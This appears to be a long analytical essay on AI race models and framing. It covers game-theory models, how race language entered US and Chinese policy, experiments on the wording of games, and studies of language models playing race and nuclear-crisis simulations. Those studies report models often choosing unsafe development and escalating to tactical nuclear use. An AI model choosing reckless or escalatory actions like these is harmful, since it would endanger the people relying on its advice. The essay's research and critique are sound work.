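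In their model, Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Neither country can choose a future without AGI, so the assumption rules out the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues studied. Abraham and colleagues call the model "mathematically neutral". The algebra may be neutral, but a policymaker who took the model as a neutral summary of the options could overlook a moratorium.

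In December 2025, RAND sent subscribers to its newsletter "for policy people" an issue titled *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reminding them that the prisoner's dilemma originated at RAND. The issue is evidence only that RAND had access to policy readers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for decision-makers, adds shared dangers to the game and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

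*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models companies instead of countries. In the model, three AI developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a common rule limited how much computing power each could put into making AI more capable, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent.

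Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", and then adjusted the strength of competition until the developers in the model chose that speed. The figures are therefore not a finding about how fast companies will race. The model adds an explanation for the speed, which is that each developer wants to beat the others to a commercial prize and ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for the rest. If the contest for the prize is removed first, this closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The share falls to 69 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

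In Gan's model, publishing every research finding at once makes developers slow down, because nobody can get ahead when the research is shared. This is compatible with the earlier result that information is dangerous, since the information in the 2013 model is about which team is ahead. An official would learn very little from either model by remembering only that "openness" is good or bad.

Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model it doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. The paper cannot have influenced the accord, because it came out two months later. According to Gan, people inside the industry already argue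 that a company that slows down may lose its lead to a rival, and they could have reached that conclusion by watching their competitors.

### Situational Awareness and AI 2027

The famous readers of narrative scenarios are better documented. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay that predicted superintelligence within about a decade. It argued that those with superintelligence would dominate those without it, and that "the free world's very survival" depended on beating the Chinese Communist Party. It called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants.

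The essay contains no payoff table, but readers have framed its case for racing as a game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes "if we don't build it, then they will" as a prisoner's dilemma argument and disputes that argument. Katzke and Futerman cited the essay as a leading case for racing and responded with a stag hunt model.

Fortune (2025) reported that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, had praised the essay on social media, and that its author was holding private discussions with technology executives, investors and policymakers. This is good evidence that he had access to decision-makers. The article also says he used the essay to launch a hedge fund, which then managed more than $1.5 billion. The fund invests mainly in chips, energy companies and data centres, so the essay may have moved money towards the build-out it predicted.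 However, investors may also have been attracted by the returns, and $1.5 billion is small compared with what the largest technology companies spend.

Governments have done much less of what "Situational Awareness" recommended. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a post on a personal blog, checked the essay's predictions and proposals in May 2026. Most of the technical forecasts Dubach examined were holding up, but the American laboratories had not voluntarily merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. The United States had loosened its export controls. Some of the deadlines had not yet passed. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "Situational Awareness" is performative rather than descriptive, because it makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. If so, its effect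 on government policy was hard to find two years after it was published.

"AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, is a story told in instalments. An American company automates its own research while China tries to catch up, partly by stealing the company's AI. In one of the two endings, the race continues and humanity loses control, and in the other the Americans slow down in time. Like *Racing to the Precipice*, it describes a race in order to warn against it.

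The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for The New York Times that May (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Vice President JD Vance was a guest on the same programme later that month (The New York Times, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). Vance reportedly told Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Asked about a pause, he did not rule one out, but worried that China would carry on.

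An admission like this is about as strong as evidence of access gets. The scenario may also have made a pause seem worth discussing to a politician who would otherwise have dismissed the idea. But it does not seem to have changed policy, since the government's AI Action Plan two months later still made winning the race its central aim. Vance's worry about China need not have come from the scenario, since it also fits how Washington had treated new technologies for years.

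### How race language entered American policy

American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, according to Transformer, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, when Facebook was in trouble over its handling of users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

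The influence of policy on AI race models is easier to see than the reverse. *Racing to the Precipice* was already four years old in 2017, but it is an unlikely source for the early race slogans. They omitted its distinctive idea, that racing teams neglect safety and make disaster more likely, and drew instead on the space race and the atomic bomb. The other formal models came after the slogans and partly in response to them. Katzke and Futerman quoted calls for a Manhattan Project, and Abraham and colleagues cited the AI Action Plan as an example of competitive pressure.

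The document most likely to have changed a decision is a commission report rather than a formal model. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared for Chinese competition. It recommended tighter export controls on chip-making equipment and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. WIRED later credited Matheny, who had worked for the commission, and other officials with the key work on these controls.

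The sequence of events, the overlap in staff and the specific recommendation all support the claim that the commission influenced the controls. Transformer reports that the controls were also partly motivated by a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, which is a strategic model expressed in words. But a government that only wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons could have imposed the same controls. The commission probably affected their timing or scope, but it's less clear that the idea of a race to AGI did.

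Trump's officials kept the language of a race but reversed much of the policy. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wanted tighter controls for the sake of the same race. The language of a race can support both selling chips to a rival and refusing to sell them, so it cannot explain why a government chose one over the other, and here it looks mostly like legitimation.

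In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats this as a sign that the race narrative had taken hold. "Situational Awareness" had appeared five months earlier, early enough to have influenced the recommendation. But Altman had used the Manhattan Project comparison in 2017, so the phrase is poor evidence that the Commission borrowed from the essay. The recommendation put the vocabulary of the race into an official document, but no matching decision followed. A month later, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea had not yet significantly affected American military or industrial policy, and Dubach's list suggests that little had changed by 2026.

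*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many of the companies' submissions to the AI Action Plan. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". By *Transformer*'s count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked the country in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules for AI training. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

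The companies' submissions may have affected particular measures, but they came too late to supply the plan's aim. Trump's January order for the plan already set the goal of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance", which Google's submission quoted and welcomed. Earlier lobbying could have supplied the aim. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement with the slogan about winning the "AI War". He had been making the case to Congress for years.

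The finished plan, published in July 2025, opened with the claim that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI. Trump had opposed Biden's safety rules before the plan existed, so the race justified deregulation he already wanted. The race argument doesn't always succeed. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI said that America would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law.

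In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente" in which democracies would develop AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips. He credited the strategy to a RAND draft. This shows that the draft reached him and gave him vocabulary, but not that it changed a decision, since a company that already favoured export controls had good reason to like the draft.

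### What Chinese officials say

Chinese leaders also use the language of rivalry. In October 2018 President Xi Jinping called on the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and called for mastery of advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. At the United Nations in 2023, the Chinese ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others.

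Abiri sees these statements as part of a Chinese version of the American argument for deregulation. His best evidence is China's July 2023 rules for generative AI, which dropped a licensing requirement included in the draft. But the final rules still required security assessments and strict control of content, and Beijing could have relaxed them simply to help its economy. Abiri notes that Chinese deliberations are so opaque that scholars have to infer motives from public messages and revised rules. These sources are enough to show that the vocabulary of a race was in use, but not whether fear of losing one changed the decision.

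The Chinese statements also seem to describe a different contest. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, is about spreading AI through industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which it would probably need for a state-led attempt at AGI. A country can want to lead in chips and factories without believing that the first to build superintelligence will rule the others. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

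Some Chinese experts worry about the effect of the American language. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race leads officials to interpret even defensive measures as offensive ones, and makes cooperation look like a concession. This claim is about how the language could work and isn't tied to a particular decision. There is a little direct testimony from a conference in Shanghai, which the American researcher Samm Sacks was attending when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, and it describes an argument that became harder to make rather than a policy that was abandoned. But it shows that Chinese advocates of AI safety had read the American plan within days and expected their opponents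 to use it against them.

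## Experiments on how race framing changes behaviour

Researchers can test whether calling something a race makes people compete by giving two groups the same choice with the same payoffs, describing it as a race to only one group, and comparing what the groups do. Hardly anyone has done this for AI, and the clearest evidence comes from an older experiment that changed only the name of a game.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

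In *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), people played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which was called the "Wall Street Game" for half of them and the "Community Game" for the rest. In the first experiment, 48 male Stanford students played seven rounds, according to Coconote, a website of study notes. About two-thirds of players cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about a third in the Wall Street Game. The name also mattered in a second experiment, conducted in Hebrew with Israeli fighter pilots.

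People who knew the players had predicted who would cooperate. Their predictions were no use, and they expected the game's name to matter much less than it did. If this is typical, politicians and analysts who call AI development a race may underestimate how much the word affects behaviour.

A player who wants only money should compete in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever it is called. Many of these players must have wanted something besides money. Perhaps the word "community" made them more generous. Or perhaps they were willing to cooperate if the other player did, which makes the game a stag hunt, and they used the name to guess what the other player would do.

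*Social Framing Effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) tried to separate these explanations by presenting the same game under two names, the "Community Game" and the "Stock Market Game". Players cooperated more in the Community Game when both chose at once, but the difference disappeared when they moved in turn or when only one of them had a choice. If the name made people more generous, it should have increased cooperation in those versions too, so the experimenters concluded that the name changes beliefs about the other player. If so, race language could push two developers across the threshold in the earlier stag hunt example, but only if each expects the other to take it seriously.

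### Does economics make people less cooperative?

An economics course exposes people to models of self-interest for much longer than a game's name does. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, found the same kind of gap as Marwell and Ames, this time in a prisoner's dilemma. About 60 per cent of economics majors defected, against 39 per cent of other students. Again, the cause could be either the teaching or the kind of student who chooses economics.

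Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or Indoctrination*, studied donations that University of Washington students could make when they registered for classes. Economics majors gave less than others, apparently because less generous students chose the subject. Students with other majors, however, became less likely to give after taking economics courses.

In *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?* (2021), Girardi and colleagues measured the same students before and after a microeconomics course and compared the changes with those in students taking a different subject. They found no discernible effect on selfishness, or on how selfish students thought other people were. Self-selection therefore probably explains most of the gap between economists and everyone else, though Bauman and Rose's result is consistent with teaching having some effect.

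A game's two-word name had more effect than an economics course, possibly because both players see the name and know that the other has seen it, whereas an economics student usually can't tell what a stranger has studied. The experiments also measured different things, since a donation to charity, unlike a choice in the game, does not depend on guessing what somebody else will do.

### A race between safe and unsafe developers

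In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paid volunteers play a game modelled on the AI race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each played a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

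The player who was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in six of nine rounds had a 60 per cent chance of a setback.

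Fernández Domingos and Han found practically no difference in how careful players were when the maximum was 60 per cent and when it was 90, although they had expected more care at 90. Players were somewhat less careful when the maximum was 10 per cent, a condition the experimenters added later. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in an earlier task, did not predict their choices.

The payoffs suggest a reason. These are average winnings in a nine-round race, in tokens per player:

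| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A single unsafe round is enough to beat a careful rival, and its payoff is almost as high at the highest risk as at the lowest. A player trying to get slightly ahead would therefore have had little reason to care about the maximum risk. The table also shows that with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two reckless players did a little better than two careful ones, so this version of the game was hardly a safety dilemma.

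After the main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. In their simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Averaged over all situations, being behind had no clear effect.

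This experiment varied the risk but not the framing. Every player heard about "technological supremacy" and saw the moves labelled as safe and unsafe, so the experiment cannot show whether race language made anyone less careful. A simple extension could test this by telling half the pairs that they were running a joint research programme, keeping the payoffs the same, and asking all players what they expected their partners to do.

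### Messages about an arms race with China

The best-known survey experiment on this subject is now mainly of historical interest. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report published in 2019, describes answers from about 2,000 Americans questioned in 2018, long before most people had used a chatbot. GovAI was then a research group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Some respondents read one of three short news articles:

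- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase that risk, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants were then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The article urging Americans to stay ahead had little effect.

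Everyone, including people who read no article, was first told that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". The experiment therefore tested arguments about what to do in a race, and doesn't show that race framing is harmless. The single positive result could also be a fluke, because the Hawking article contained the same warning about war and did not have the same effect, and three articles and two questions gave six chances for a positive result to appear by chance.

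Respondents mostly did not see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Their answers about investment and cooperation were almost unrelated, and many favoured both. People who had read the Musk article were more likely to treat the two as alternatives.

More recent surveys have asked about the race without randomly varying how they describe it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent of 3,488 adults considered it extremely or very important. Pew's respondents were three times as likely to think China was ahead as to think the United States was.

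Yet believing they are behind has not made most Americans want to race at any cost. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) made voters choose, and most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had people in seven countries choose between randomly varied sets of rules, and on average they favoured safety over innovation.

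Such answers depend on what the question includes. In the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that also conducts polls, support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when respondents could choose standards for them instead. A poll that asks only whether America should lead will likewise show more enthusiasm for a race than one that mentions the downsides.

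### Testing a competition message on legislators

Few framing experiments have involved people who set AI policy. The closest took place in late 2021, when researchers working with a think tank emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators about AI. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others only introduced the think tank. The researchers also varied whether an email stressed technological competition or ethics. They recorded who clicked on links and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

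Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories engaged state legislators as much as expert information did. A race scenario like "AI 2027" may therefore hold an official's attention as well as a technical paper would. But state legislators do not negotiate with China, and the experiment measured their interest in a subject, whereas the study of Brazilian mayors and tax letters measured policy adoption.

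### Language models as players

The text used to train language models probably includes a good deal of nuclear strategy and commentary on AI races. If that writing has made the models more competitive, it could affect the advice they give. Two studies from 2026 show how models play strategic games, but neither establishes what causes their choices.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven AI models and the human players behaved in Fernández Domingos and Han's race. Humans chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Most models repeated a few of the eleven patterns of play that the researchers identified, while the humans showed all of them.

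Changing the instructions to describe a company's executive as very fond of risk rather than very cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. Being instructed to act like a risk-taker is different from being one, but the result shows that a user could easily get reckless or careful play from the same model.

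Pham and colleagues also came close to testing framing directly. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same game inside eight different stories. It never made an unsafe choice in the technology story, but made unsafe choices up to about a third of the time in others. This is weak evidence that a technology race makes the model more careful, because the differences between stories vanished when the researchers swapped the meanings of P and Q, the code letters for the moves. The model also failed a test of whether it could follow the game, updating the state of play correctly only 12.5 per cent of the time. It seems to have been reacting to superficial features of the prompt. Pham and colleagues do not trace any of the models' choices to strategic texts.

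*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) has attracted far more attention. Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, and in two of those cases a simulated accident had made a model's chosen action more extreme.

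Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, usually after restraining itself. It won three-quarters of the games with one by escalating much further. However, the games with deadlines also used different crises, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the crisis.

Payne suggests that the models' readiness to use tactical weapons may reflect Cold War writing in their training data, much of which treated such weapons as usable. He does not test this explanation, and he also suggests cold calculation and a lack of human fear as possible causes. The simulation also contained Cold War strategy. Its two leaders resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, and its list of actions adapts Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", a series of steps from diplomatic protest to nuclear war. The prompts also mentioned "escalation control", so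 model output about controlling escalation might have come from Kahn's books, the prompt or both.

Payne replies that the historical setting cannot have dictated the three models' choices, because they behaved very differently with the same leaders and crises. That is right, but the setting could still have made all three more aggressive, and the study included no games without it for comparison.

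The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore tended to lose territory, which may explain the absence of concessions better than anything in the models' training text. Schelling's Camp David games, in which officials never came close to using the bombers, had no such scoring.

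Researchers could isolate the influence of strategic texts more easily in AI models than in people. They could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the works of Kahn, Schelling and their successors, then run both through the same simulated crises. A cheaper experiment would have some models read a race scenario before the simulation and others read an unrelated text of the same length.

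### From volunteers to governments

The players in the AI race experiment were anonymous strangers who could earn a bonus of at most £5. A name or a slogan should matter most in this situation, because the players knew little about each other beyond the moves they had seen. Governments have embassies, spies and decades of experience with their rivals, and they can talk to each other. They can also change the game, for example by agreeing on inspections, whereas the players could only choose between two buttons.

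Many people contribute to a government's decision, and this could make a framing effect larger or smaller. Suppose five officials vote independently on whether to show restraint. If a change of framing lowers each one's chance of favouring restraint from two-thirds to one-third, as in the Wall Street Game, the chance of a majority for restraint falls from 79 to 21 per cent. But if the officials have firmer views, and the change lowers each one's chance only from 90 to 80 per cent, the chance of a majority falls from 99 to 94 per cent.

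The gap is even wider for the simulated nuclear crises. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would let a machine make a nuclear decision or blindly follow its advice. It points out that American law calls for a human in the loop, and that a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for making nuclear decisions. This is a good answer to headlines about chatbots eager for nuclear war, but it is less reassuring about ordinary staff work, where an aide could use a language model to draft a leader's options and the leader might never know.

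Even with larger stakes and more realistic players, experiments would still differ from politics in how people come to hear about a race. Researchers assign the race framing at random, whereas in politics, people who already want more spending or fewer rules may choose it to justify those policies.

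## Does publishing AI race models entrench competition?

Researchers worried about the effects of race language before most of the AI race models appeared. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the danger of an actual AI race from the danger of telling people there is one. Either might lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambitions in AI.

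Their warning concerned rhetoric in general. Applied to published models, it becomes an argument with five premises:

1. Decision-makers in government and industry meet the models.
2. The models change what they expect their rivals to do.
3. Those expectations change what they do.
4. The real situation is one in which expectations can tip the outcome.
5. Without the models, the competitive view would be weaker.

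If all five premises are true, publishing race models entrenches competition. Each premise needs its own support, because several plausible premises can still be unlikely to all be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be only 33 per cent. The argument may also hold for some decisions but not others.

### Readers in Washington and Beijing

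Some decision-makers have encountered race models. Vice President Vance, for example, has reportedly read "AI 2027". But many officials seem to have had a race in mind already. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Transformer, write that one of the questions they hear most often from officials in Washington is who is winning. Officials who ask this already assume there is a race. The texts that reach senior people also tend to be scenarios and slogans rather than formal models.

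A model might still change what governments expect of each other, including governments it wasn't written for. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, points out that when American companies warn Washington about China, Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders believed that whoever comes second in AI faces permanent subjugation, they would have a reason to do whatever it took to catch up. If they couldn't, they might try to stop the leader, perhaps by disrupting its chip supply. A text urging Americans to race can alarm Chinese readers even if they think its account of China is nonsense, because it is evidence of what Americans may do.

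However, governments have better evidence about each other than published models provide. Werner's own examples of Chinese reactions include limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund. Both came after American restrictions on chips, and Beijing could have responded to those restrictions without reading anything about superintelligence. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade, so it continued an existing policy.

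### From expectations to decisions

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has come close to explicitly linking expectations to decisions. When he ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of military systems, he said that military AI was going to be a race and that "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system pursues aims its users did not intend. Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote him in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* as an example of how the idea of a race undermines safety.

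They also concede that a race may only give developers "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety, which would be legitimation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. According to Transformer, the website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm invests in technology companies, so it had reason to oppose the bill whatever it believed about China.

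Believing in a race also doesn't force anyone to accept more danger. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI developers of using a supposed arms race to justify looser standards for military AI than engineers apply to other hazardous systems. They contrast the developers with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and who proposed, during a real arms race, that nuclear power should never cause more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr's limit was for power stations, though, and nobody expected a delay in building those to lose a war, so the comparison makes the Cold War look a little more cautious than it was.

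### Is it a race at all?

Many people are building AI as fast as they can, but this does not show that speed is good for them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines a room of chess champions playing chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Grace also compares AI developers to cities that are each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates, afraid that an enemy will get its horse in first. None of them knows whether its horse contains treasure or soldiers.

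If racing is a mistake whatever rivals do, expectations about rivals cannot lead a well-informed developer to race. A race model could still do harm by convincing a developer that its own superintelligence would benefit it. But Grace's image leaves out a danger that makes rivals' choices matter. A state that builds no superintelligence can still be harmed by one that another state has lost control of, whereas a city is safe from the soldiers in its horse if it leaves the horse outside the gates.

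Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of a race because it implies a finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but military AI has no comparable endpoint, and knowledge about AI spreads so quickly that a leader's progress helps its followers advance. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. Competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but they attribute those leads to factories and manufacturing know-how, which are harder to copy than an algorithm.

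If they are right, expectations matter more than in a single sprint. A contest with no end is a repeated game, and in the earlier example of two developers choosing every year, both lasting restraint and constant racing were stable. Quick copying also shrinks the prize for being first, which makes the game less like a prisoner's dilemma.

This argument might fail if AI can improve itself, because a small lead could then grow instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson doubted this in May 2026, arguing that returns usually diminish and that chips and electricity would become the bottleneck. Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This makes one lasting winner more plausible than it seemed in May, but it does not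 show that a lead would last.

Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", another name for a self-fulfilling prophecy like Merton's example of two arming nations. This is a real possibility, but they do not trace any particular increase in investment to the metaphor.

### What would remain without the models

According to Transformer, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, American policy circles combined the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance with the beliefs that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. Without this model, the Biden administration would have had less reason to treat every shipment of chips as a move in a race to AGI.

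But officials who rejected the model continued to use race language. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His colleagues kept talking about winning the race, by which they now meant selling American technology to as much of the world as possible. This suggests that the competitive view does not depend on any one account of what the race is for.

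Commercial competition would remain. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Karpf thought Anthropic was winning, and noted that it was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The leading American companies compete mainly with one another, so fear of China cannot be the main reason for their hurry.

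Military rivalry also has causes other than published models. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, thought the arms-race framing was wrong and counterproductive, yet they considered it worth investing to outpace rivals in military and intelligence uses of AI. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, writes that the American lead rests mainly on computing power, that China is determined to catch up, and that Beijing's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to blunt the American advantage. He gives no evidence for that reading of Chinese motives, but a government that shared it would compete even if no one had published a race model.

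Removing the formal models would probably do little to weaken the competitive view, since the slogans came before most of them. If people stopped believing that the first to build powerful AI wins everything, a good deal might change, especially how much danger they will accept for the sake of speed. Pascal and Hwang also suggest that countries that see AI as an arms race are less willing to share data and software for common problems such as disaster response. Researchers could look for this less dramatic effect.

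### Warnings that work against a race

Published work can also discourage competition. An anthology from Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026) challenges the idea that AI is a zero-sum competition, and its contributors include Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy. Several of the formal models are also warnings, and if enough readers act on a warning, the outcome it predicts may not happen.

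Such a model usually suggests both that rivals will race, which makes restraint look riskier, and that racing is dangerous, which makes restraint look better. Someone who hears only the slogan is told that rivals will race but not that racing is dangerous. In the stag hunt with two AI developers, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival restrains is above two-thirds. If a developer comes to believe that racing is worse by *d* than it had thought, whatever the rival does, the threshold falls to (2 − *d*)/3. Suppose a developer that puts the chance at 0.7, and so restrains, reads a paper that lowers its estimate to 0.5. It will now race unless the paper also convinces it that racing is worse by more than half a point.

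Sometimes a rival really is racing, and officials need to know. Werner thinks AI companies could reasonably raise the alarm if China were fully committed and accelerating while the United States lagged behind. But Werner saw no sign of this in 2024, when China seemed to be about a year behind.

With the original payoffs, a government can lose more from false reassurance than from false alarm. Suppose the real chance that a rival will show restraint is 0.2, and an optimistic author persuades a government to show restraint. The government loses 1.4 on average compared with racing. If the real chance is 0.8 and a pessimistic author persuades it to race, it loses 0.4 on average compared with restraint. But if the pessimist persuades both governments, each ends up with 2 instead of 4. A government deciding alone therefore has some reason to prefer pessimistic advice, although both would be better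 off if neither received it.

### The moves towards restraint in 2026

One leading company slowed down a little in 2026, which should not have happened if race models had locked developers into competition. Goldstein discusses a report that Anthropic published that June on AI that improves itself. The company's argument was itself a race model. It thought that slowing down would probably be good, but that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Otherwise "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carried on might take the lead.

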